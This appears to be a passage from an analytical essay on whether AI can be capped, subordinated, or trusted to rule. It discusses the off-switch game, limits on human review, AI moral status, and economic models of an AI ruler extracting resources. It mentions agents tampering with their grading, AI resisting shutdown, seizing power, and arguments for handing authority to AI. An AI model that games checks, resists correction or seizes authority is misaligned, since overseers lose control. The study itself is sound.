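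If Congress passed the act, it would end the race among American companies, since none could gain by breaking a law that courts enforced against all of them, but it would not bind China. Katzke and Futerman suggest a commitment to hold back on condition that the other side does too, which could help here. Congress could, for example, pass a ban that took effect only when China adopted an equivalent one and let inspectors in. This would remove the danger of holding back alone, but only while the inspections were reliable.

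No international effort has yet set a ceiling on AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. An agreement without the two leading states can't end the race between them, although the shared alerts might help its members notice trouble sooner.

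*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. This principle does not limit how capable AI can be, so the compact is closer to subordination than to containment. However, a ceiling on capability would also need the compact's disclosures and independent checks.

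### Test bans and battleships

Arms races waste money on all sides, yet states rarely agree to end them. To explain why, Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Agreements work best when inspectors can tell banned technology from civilian technology, and when the banned technology isn't mixed in with a country's other activities.

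The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 met both conditions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout drifts across borders, so each side could detect a forbidden test without sending anyone into the other's territory. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no country has carried one out since 1980. The treaty also required little sacrifice, which is partly why it lasted. Countries could still develop better bombs by testing underground, and the nuclear powers went on to conduct more than a thousand such tests.

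The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could keep. Japan was allowed three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Battleships are hard to hide, and the treaty halted most battleship construction for over a decade. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build large ones until another treaty restricted them in 1930. Japan came to resent its smaller share, gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits two years later. The other powers had no means short of war to keep Japan in the treaty.

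Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning describes a shift like the one naval planners made when a treaty limited battleships and they built cruisers instead. Breaches of a cap on computation would at first be visible, though less so than atmospheric nuclear tests, because the largest training runs need huge data centres. But a state that gave up general AI would lose most of the income it might bring, and would have no substitute like the underground tests that remained available to states that stopped testing in the atmosphere.

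When Japan left the naval treaty, its rivals had years to respond, because a battleship takes years to build. A state that left an AI agreement with its chips and researchers already in place might need only months to build what the agreement banned. If it could win permanently before its rivals caught up, they would have to start racing as soon as they suspected it was about to leave. Setting the ceiling well below general AI would give them more time, but it would also make the agreement harder to reach, because states would have to give up more of AI's benefits to people.

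## Subordination of AI to human authority

Capping AI's abilities deprives people of whatever the forbidden systems would have produced. Subordination would avoid that loss by limiting AI's authority instead. For subordination to last, AI has to accept human decisions, and people have to keep making them even when it would be quicker to leave them to AI.

### Two arguments that AI would defer

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that AI will serve people because people will set its goals. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has little to do with intelligence. Apes compete for rank because rank helped their ancestors reproduce. AI has no such ancestors, so it would want power only if somebody built it to. LeCun's 2022 design for an autonomous machine has a component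 that scores how good each situation is for the machine. Designers would put the machine's basic drives and safeguards in this component because training can't alter it.

For this to work, developers must be able to give AI the goals they intend. The OpenAI agents that tampered with their grading system did something nobody wanted, even though people designed their training. Power must also not be useful for achieving the goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answers that designers would add goals that forbid such behaviour and would correct mistakes as they found them. This assumes that they can install the extra goals accurately and will notice mistakes in time.

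Russell expects designers to get the goals wrong, so in *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because someone reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do harm. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues modeled this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

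Let U be the value of the machine's plan to a person. If the machine goes ahead without asking, its expected payoff is E[U], the average of U over its possible values. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it asks, and the person knows U and decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive. Asking is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as much as either alternative.

Suppose an AI wants to reorganise a hospital's appointments. It thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting alone is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 6, so it asks. But people make mistakes. If p is the AI's confidence that the plan is good and e is the chance that the person decides wrongly, asking is worth 10p − 10e and acting alone is worth 20p − 10. The AI asks only if

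e < 1 − p.

The AI defers to a person only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60% confidence, it will defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time. At 99% confidence, it will defer only to someone who is wrong no more than 1% of the time. An AI that keeps learning about people will therefore defer less and less. This may do no harm if its confidence is justified, but people no longer have the final say, and they can't correct the AI if its confidence is misplaced.

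Delay has a similar effect. With p at 0.95 and e at 0.01, asking is worth 9.4 and acting alone is worth 9. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of asking by more than 0.4, the AI acts alone.

Russell's argument therefore depends on the machine remaining uncertain about what people want, and on people remaining better judges of that than the machine. It also depends on developers building AI this way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) relates the off-switch result to AI agents that optimise a measurable stand-in for what people want. Such an agent is confident about the stand-in, so it has reason to resist correction.

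### When review becomes the slowest step

People would still have to check an AI that always deferred to them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a car owner, relies on an agent, such as a mechanic, who knows more about the job and may want something different. The owner can inspect the repair, but that takes the time and skill the owner hired the mechanic to provide.

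Suppose a software firm has ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week. A change to the firm's program takes eight hours to write and one hour for a colleague to review, so the firm completes about 44 changes a week. Then AI takes over the writing and can produce 4,000 changes a week. If the engineers spend all their time on review, they can approve 400. The firm now completes about nine times as many changes, but that is only a tenth of what its AI could write.

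This limit is known as Amdahl's law. However much one step of a process speeds up, the remaining steps limit how fast the whole process can go. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, applies the law to AI research, where training runs still last months and data centres take years to build. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, reports that something like the imaginary firm's problem has already appeared there, with AI moving the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

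Suppose a rival with the same staff and the same AI releases all 4,000 changes and reviews only 400. A change is worth $1,000, but one in fifty contains a fault that costs the firm $20,000 unless a reviewer catches it, so an unreviewed change is worth $600 on average. The careful firm makes $400,000 a week and the rival makes $2.56 million. The rival can cut its prices until the careful firm copies it or closes, even if everyone at the careful firm believes in human oversight.

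The rival's choice may still be bad for everyone else. If each fault also costs customers $60,000, the 3,600 unreviewed changes cost them $4.32 million a week, twice what the rival gains by releasing them. A law that made the rival pay for this damage would remove its reason to skip review, if somebody could trace the damage and the rival could afford to pay.

A sensible firm would also give its reviewers the riskiest changes first. If the riskiest tenth of a week's 4,000 changes contained half of the 80 faults, the week's 400 reviews would catch 40 of them. People can keep authority without checking everything, just as ministers don't read every letter their ministry sends. But with 4,000 changes a week, an AI will probably be the one deciding which are risky.

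AI companies face the same pressure when they use one model to build the next. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei has proposed a compulsory cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor. Every company covered by the law would have to wait, so none would fall behind the others by using the time to check its model.

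### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini and colleagues built a model of the whole economy around this bottleneck. In it, the cost of automating a task keeps falling because compute and recorded knowledge keep growing. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because verification takes human time and experience, and some results take years to appear. They sort work into four kinds by comparing the two costs.

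| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Adding up an invoice belongs in the safe industrial zone. A pension fund's investment plan for the next thirty years may belong in the runaway risk zone, since AI can write it in a minute and nobody will know for decades whether it was good. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

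In their account, whether a task can be automated depends on whether it can be measured, however much skill or prestige it involves. They define the measurability gap as m_A − m_H, where m_A is how well a machine-readable measure captures an AI's performance and m_H is how well people can measure and enforce the checking. For example, a program either passes its automated tests or fails them, but whether its code is clear enough for others to maintain is a matter of judgement.

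METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this difference directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected many changes that passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. Better models will write more acceptable code, but that won't make the human judges more consistent. In Russell's terms, e may be quite large even among experts.

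The model's main equations describe effective labour, the useful work that an economy gets from people and AI together:

L_E = L_nm^(1−α) × L_m^α

L_nm = S_nm × T_nm

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

L_nm is the capacity for work that nobody can yet measure, including steering and verifying AI. It is the product of human expertise, S_nm, and the time people spend on such work, T_nm. L_m is the capacity for measurable work. People can spend time T_m doing this work themselves or leave it to AI agents. L_a is the amount of work the agents do, and s_v is the share of it that people can verify. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to measurable work. Once a check becomes measurable, it counts in the model as ordinary work that AI can do.

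Suppose α is one half, people leave all measurable work to AI, and they can verify half of the 100 units of work that agents do. If agents then do 10,000 units and people can still verify half of them, effective labour rises tenfold. But if the verifiable share falls to one in 200, people can verify only 50 units, the same as before, so effective labour does not grow and unverified work rises from 50 units to 9,950.

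In the model, this unverified work uses real resources to produce things that meet their targets without giving people what they wanted. Catalini and colleagues call the result a Trojan Horse externality, because the firm that deploys the agents collects the gains while everyone else shares the hidden costs.

They conclude that the capacity to verify strictly caps the value people get from AI, but the equations support a weaker claim. Even with human checking held constant, effective labour grows without limit if verified agent work does, so there is a cap only if the verifiable share falls as fast as the number of agents rises. The assumption that unverified work is useless is also too strong. Most people never check their bank's arithmetic, but they have some assurance that it is right because errors could damage the bank's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

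### Why keeping a human in the loop may not last

Many companies reassure the public that a human remains in the loop, reviewing or approving what AI does. Catalini and colleagues argue that this arrangement is unstable because it uses up the expertise it depends on.

People become experts partly by doing routine work. A junior lawyer who has read a thousand ordinary contracts can spot an odd clause in the next one. If AI reads the ordinary contracts, the firm saves money now but has nobody to promote in fifteen years. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI mostly assisted people.

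Existing experts also help replace themselves. A tax adviser who records why some returns look suspicious produces training data for an AI that will spot such returns without the adviser. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Each adviser does better by selling this knowledge, even if advisers as a group lose, because somebody else will sell it otherwise.

Both processes can happen without anyone breaking a rule or any AI disobeying. In Greif and Laitin's terms, human expertise is a quasi-parameter. Firms treat it as fixed, but their decisions gradually reduce it. A human reviewer may still sign every approval after losing the ability to tell a good decision from a bad one.

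Having AI check AI works when the check is measurable. Otherwise, Catalini and colleagues think it creates false confidence, because similar systems tend to have the same blind spots. If an AI misreads a clause when drafting a contract, a copy of that AI will probably misread it too.

They describe two economies that could result. In the hollow economy, measured output soars while people get less of what they want and lose the ability to direct what happens. In the augmented economy, the capacity to verify grows along with the capacity to produce, and people can safely use far more of what AI makes. Three countervailing forces could push an economy towards the better outcome:

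- **Observability** means tools that condense an AI's behaviour into signals an expert can check quickly. If such a tool cut review from an hour to ten minutes, the ten engineers could approve 2,400 changes a week instead of 400. It would also have to show them what they needed to see, and cryptographic records of what the AI actually did would help with that.
- **Accelerated mastery** replaces lost apprenticeships with simulated practice, much as pilots rehearse engine failures on the ground. Practice still takes time, and Catalini and colleagues count it against the same fixed budget as work, so a firm has to give up some output today to have competent reviewers later.
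- **Graceful degradation** means building AI that falls back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check it. An agent managing a power grid might keep to a standard schedule until an engineer was available.

All three cost money or slow a firm down, so a firm that skips them gains the same advantage as the rival that skipped review. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to make firms pay for the risks they impose on others and to fund verification tools as a public good. Without such measures, good tools might exist but not be widely used.

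Catalini and colleagues also dispute Restrepo's conclusion that people would not be missed. They argue that people would be missed as directors and verifiers, because unsupervised agents would drain the economy. This is plausible while AI can do most work but can't reliably judge it. However, they also expect judgement to become automatable as more of it becomes measurable. An AI that could do all economically valuable work could also do the checking, unless customers specifically wanted a human to do it. People would still have to tell AI what they wanted, but that would take much less of their time. Human review would then be an expense that served only to preserve human authority, and firms would face the most competitive pressure to cut it.

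### Where authority sits now

AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it.

Google DeepMind's figures for its research staff, reported by Huxiu, show how much people still contribute. By September 2026 AI was making 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to add code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the rest, people chose the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of its models, likewise found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole and that humans remained involved.

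These figures measure involvement, which can differ from authority. An owner who gives one instruction a year may have complete authority over a company, and an engineer who makes ten corrections may only be helping an AI finish a project that the engineer doesn't understand. But the figures do show that removing people would have damaged most of the work at DeepMind in 2026, so competition did not yet favour removing them.

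More recent statements from DeepMind suggest this is changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in its recent progress. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's compute and decide which experiments to run with it. People can still read the agents' reasoning, and Kavukcuoglu says full self-improvement is far away. But choosing experiments is closer to authority than writing code is, and DeepMind has not disclosed how much compute the agents control.

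Experts disagree about what such changes mean. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers expect fully automated AI research that people would struggle to understand or control. Others regard the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software.

Individuals also hand decisions to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using a tool that let them study patterns without reading users' messages. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the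 user was severely vulnerable.

Most of the worrying conversations concerned personal matters such as relationships and health. Over a hundred or more exchanges, some users asked the chatbot exactly what to write in romantic messages and when to send them. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted sending messages it had written because the words did not feel like their own.

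Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in most cases, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. They don't count every kind of deference as a loss. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, can still get where they want to go with a satellite receiver. By this standard, most chatbot use did not reduce people's authority over their own lives.

Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is uncertain, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations positively more often than other conversations. Companies that train AI on such ratings may therefore unintentionally teach it to encourage dependence, and a company that trained its AI to encourage people to rely on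 their own judgement might lose customers.

Whether the AI itself would accept human authority is harder to measure. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. It judged Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

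METR had reached a similar verdict on a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

If current AI is low-risk because its capabilities are limited, then it is subordinate partly because it could not achieve much by disobeying. Developers are trying to remove that limit. METR's judgement therefore makes the good behaviour of current systems weak evidence for either LeCun's or Russell's view of future ones, though either could still be right.

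### Servants who might have interests

Permanent subordination might also be morally wrong. If some AIs have interests, for example because they can suffer or have projects they care about, keeping them as property and making them work without pay would resemble slavery. Nobody knows whether any AI has such interests.

In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen argued that designers could make robots that want to serve. He reasoned that forcing someone to do laundry all day is wrong because they would rather do something else. A robot that loved laundry would be doing what it most wanted, and Petersen doubts that creating it would wrong anyone. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. In a 2020 essay, they imagine a conscious space probe whose designers made it glad to dive into the sun for a small scientific gain. They don't think its gladness is enough to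 make this acceptable, because the designers chose its values to suit themselves. They argue that an AI with humanlike moral standing should have enough self-respect to value its own life, and enough freedom to reconsider the values it started with.

Both arguments could affect stability indirectly, through what AIs and people do. An AI whose interests conflict with its service has a reason to resist, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Willing service removes that reason, so Petersen's reply would make subordination more stable as well as easier to defend, if designers can carry it out. Schwitzgebel and Garza's AI would be less predictable, because it would be free to reconsider its values and might decide to stop serving.

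People who sympathise with AIs could also end the arrangement. In 1833, Britain's Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, although slave-grown sugar still made some people rich. It also agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica had revolted less than two years earlier, and campaigners in Britain, many of whom had nothing to gain financially, had been petitioning Parliament for decades. If millions of voters came to believe that AIs were suffering, they might demand the AIs' release even if the AIs had no power of their own.

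If AIs served willingly, a campaign to free them would be weaker but might still arise. Few people want to free sheepdogs, which seem to enjoy herding. But an AI can talk, and campaigners could argue, as Schwitzgebel and Garza do, that someone designed it to be content.

Owners would also find it hard to prove that their AIs were really content to serve. A company that retrains every AI that asks to do something else will end up with AIs that say they are happy, whether or not they are. For its own safety and the AIs' sake, the company would need either evidence that did not depend on what the AIs said or a way for them to complain without being punished.

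## Rule by AI

AI could gain final authority by seizing power. People could also leave it so many decisions that they could no longer judge its work and their approval became a formality, or they could deliberately hand over authority because they believed AI would govern better. In each case, people could no longer overrule the AI, so their lives would depend on its goals and on whether they were still useful to it.

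### The stationary bandit

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson asked why people might prefer living under a warlord to being raided by bandits. Roving bandits take everything they find, since anything they leave will go to the next gang. Villagers who expect this grow little more than they can eat. A bandit who settles down and drives the other gangs away can also tax next year's harvest, so this stationary bandit takes only part of the crop and may even pay for irrigation. Olson called such a ruler's stake in what its subjects produce an "encompassing interest".

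The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, which in the example requires zinc that people own. If punishing theft would cost a government less than the theft would cost people, the AI buys its zinc. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish.

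In the first, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them. Let S be what an AI gets in a year when it takes everything, T what it gets when it takes little enough that people stay, and s what it gets in each later year if people leave. S is the largest and s the smallest. The choice resembles that of a state tempted to break an agreement not to build general AI. If δ is again the weight given to next year's payoff relative to this year's, the AI holds back if

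δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S at 100, T at 30 and s at 10, the threshold is 0.78. This protection fails if the AIs collude, or if none takes less than the others. Moving also helps people less if most of what they own is land.

In the second case a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The condition for restraint is the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Like Olson's stationary bandit, the AI taxes people regularly, but it gives them nothing in return. It could also enslave them. Thompson argues that a patient slave-owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, but this rules out little besides pointless cruelty.

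In the third case the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect next year's output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay before people mine it. Suppose a trade is worth E to the AI and ignoring people is worth I, because it could spend the effort on something else. The zinc arrives later, so the AI discounts its value by a factor β. It pays in advance if

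β ≥ I/E.

If E is 10 and I is 8, β must be at least 0.8. Otherwise the AI leaves people alone, and they stay poor. When the condition holds, people do better than under the stationary bandit, because the AI pays them instead of taxing them.

Thompson takes this case from Peter Leeson's study of west central Africa in the late precolonial period, where villagers kept little worth stealing, and stronger, armed traders paid them in advance for goods such as ivory and rubber. But the same region had earlier supplied more than five million captives to the Atlantic slave trade. Raiders who found no goods to steal could take the villagers instead. So refusing to produce protects people only if the AI cannot force them to work.

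Thompson concludes that an AI ruler would take everything only if it were impatient and people could neither punish it nor leave.

### When the ruler needs people less

All three cases assume that people make something the AI wants. Thompson justifies this by comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might leave work such as mining zinc to people while it did something more valuable. But as with wages, the AI would compare what people produce with what it could do with the land and energy they use.

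Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if the AI took nothing, and that their output falls in a straight line to zero as the fraction the AI takes, t, rises to one. They then produce 100(1 − t) units, of which the AI collects 100t(1 − t). The AI collects the most by taking half, in which case people produce 50 units and keep 25.

Now suppose that when people produce less, the AI can use the resources they no longer need. Let v be what it makes from the resources that people would have used to produce one unit. Its total income is

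100t(1 − t) + 100vt,

and its best rate is (1 + v)/2, up to a maximum of 1.

| AI's output from the resources behind one human unit (v) | Best rate of taking | Share of the AI's income that comes from people | Units people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 67% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 11% | 1 |
| 1 or more | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The ruler becomes harsher as its own use of the resources improves, because it now gains something when people produce less. People would run short of food well before the last row. The cause is competition for resources, not the small size of the human economy. If the AI had no use for people's land and energy, its best rate would stay at one half even if human output were a billionth of its income, though collecting it might not be worth the effort.

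An AI that needs nothing from people could still harm them by accident, for example by polluting the air. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to pollute less, but it may not want anything they can offer.

The argument also depends on the AI being patient. Thompson expects it to be, because software can have backups and no natural lifespan. But a long life does not by itself make waiting worthwhile. An AI that could expand its factories by 40% a year would value a unit of income next year at 1/1.4, or 0.71, of a unit today. That is below the earlier example's threshold of 0.78, so it would take everything now and invest it. A serious threat of rebellion could also make the AI greedier, because a ruler that saw a 25% chance of losing power each year would value next year's income at no more than 0.75 of this year's.

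A secure ruler may even gain by limiting what it takes. Suppose people produce 50 units when the AI taxes them at 50% and they fear it will raise the rate later, but 80 when they trust a permanent cap of 40%. The AI collects 25 units without the cap and 32 with it. Thompson therefore thinks even a misaligned AI might adopt a fixed tax schedule or promise a fair hearing before taking anything. Such promises face the commitment problem that Mohseni modelled, because the AI gains from keeping them only as long as it wants the extra output.

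### Why rule by AI could last

Human dictatorships are often fragile when the ruler dies, but an AI ruler would not need an heir. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos to continue the regime. Yet Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death in 1975, with the new king's support.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This claim does not address how likely people or AIs are to build them.

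The first step is to preserve the goals. A written constitution leaves room for dispute about what its drafters would have wanted in a new situation. With AGI, an institution could store an entire artificial mind that gives fairly clear judgements about such situations. Error correction, which repairs damaged data using extra information stored with it, would keep the mind exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local accidents.

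Preserving a mind doesn't stop its values from changing as it learns. For an important decision, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original, tell it what it needs to know and follow its advice. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them vote. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of drifting from the original values, the chance that a majority of eleven copies will drift is about one in 3,400. But voting doesn't protect against an argument that changes every copy's mind in the same way.

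AI could also do all the institution's work, so the ruler would not depend on officials and soldiers who might disobey. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

Such a ruler could keep its goals long after it stopped needing people. An AI that spared people only for their output would stop sparing them once it had a better use for their resources, and this would not make its power less secure. Durable rule is therefore safe for people only if the goals that the institution preserves include concern for them.

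### What could still end it

An early AI ruler might lack these protections. *AGI and Lock-in* does not assume that stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI existed, because AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop. A government that drifted into relying on ordinary commercial AI might be much easier to dislodge than one designed to last.

Learning could also undermine the ruler's goals. Well-informed copies might support a policy that less-informed copies rejected, and it might be unclear which were right. A cautious institution could ban the lines of thought that caused such disagreements, and in the extreme case stop all philosophy and technological progress. That would protect the original goals but could leave the institution unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Institutions that allowed inquiry to continue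 might all converge on similar values, in which case their founders' choices would matter less.

The longest estimates also assume a ruler with no serious rival. Competition would protect people in Thompson's first case, but it would also leave each AI open to defeat by the others. People are therefore unlikely to get both a choice of rulers and a ruler that lasts forever. Once a single AI dominated, few outside events could remove it. Global natural disasters are rare, and their main danger is dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, which an AI with other energy sources could survive. The remaining threats are more powerful aliens and, eventually, the exhaustion of usable resources.

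Finally, the ruler's own goals might specify when it should stop ruling. If an institution's goals give certain people the power to change it, it can be stable against everything except their decisions. This matters most if people choose to hand over authority, because they could then write such a power into the terms.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly in late 2026 about whether people should choose rule by AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called a silent consensus in the industry that AI will take over the direction of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball replied that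 they had overestimated the speed of change, since earlier believers would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment. He conceded that if AI-run companies began to outcompete human-run ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The article also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview he favoured turning life-critical decisions over to AI, but he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions. An Anthropic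 spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

The same article quoted two of Anthropic's rivals, neither of whom had named the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

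Amodei replied that day in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed handing government over to AI but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

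Observers disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the denial did not address Amodei's earlier remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argued that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The companies involved compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, so each had a commercial reason to present itself as the one that would keep people in charge.

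Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it depends on who can change the instructions. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights still governs itself if the council can decide that buses should have priority. But if nobody on the council can tell what a change would do, and AI also advises the council on whether to make it, the city has handed over part of its government along with the task. Castro observes that the industry is finding it harder to separate governing from doing tasks.

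Earlier that month, the writer Ruxandra Teslo had objected to the hopeful version of the idea, in which an AI looks after people well but decides where civilisation goes. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. This objection would stand even if the AI never made a mistake. Parents who chose their adult daughter's job and husband might choose better than she would, but she would still have lost something. Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

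### The case for handing over authority

The simplest case for a handover is that AI might make better decisions. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drivers caused a tenth as many deaths, insisting on human drivers would cause more than a million extra deaths a year. Mills describes supporters who extend this argument to medicine and disaster prevention, and conclude that refusing to hand over control could become unethical. But the argument supports automating tasks more clearly than it supports giving up government, since a city can let AI drive every car and still elect its council.

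A better argument for rule by AI compares it with the alternatives. Mowshowitz does not want a handover, but he writes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every other plan he knows is worse or too unstable to last. If people build it and keep it obedient, a president or a few executives may end up commanding it, and firms or states that wait for human approval may lose to those that don't. An AI with good values might treat most people better than a human dictator with an army of obedient machines would. It could also enforce an arms treaty between states that do not trust each other.

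People could hand over only some decisions to AI. *AGI and Lock-in* gives two examples of narrower goals that an institution might preserve: keeping future decisions democratic and enforcing a ban on certain weapons. An AI with only those duties would resemble a constitutional court, which can strike down some laws while voters decide most questions. This arrangement answers much of Teslo's objection about self-government, though people who never agreed to it would still be bound by it. It also requires an AI that will stay within its duties, and METR's October review found that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment even in its own current models.

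### Could people take authority back?

A right to dismiss the AI would seem to reduce the risk. If people could use this right in practice, they would still hold final authority, and the arrangement would be a form of subordination. But the AI would be less willing to respect the right in the situations where people most needed it.

Suppose self-government is worth 50 a year, rule by a good AI is worth 100, and rule by a bad one is worth −1,000. People think the AI has a 90% chance of being good. A permanent handover is then worth −10 a year on average, so they should refuse. If they could always dismiss a bad AI, the handover would be worth 95 a year in the long run, ignoring the harm it did before they noticed. The handover is better than self-government if the chance of dismissing a bad AI is above 57%. Evidence that good AIs step down when asked doesn't help show that people could dismiss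 a bad one this reliably.

The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency power for no more than six months at a time. For about three centuries they gave it back, often early. Then in 82 BC Sulla took the office with no time limit and an army loyal to him. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The time limit had worked while Rome's other institutions could enforce it.

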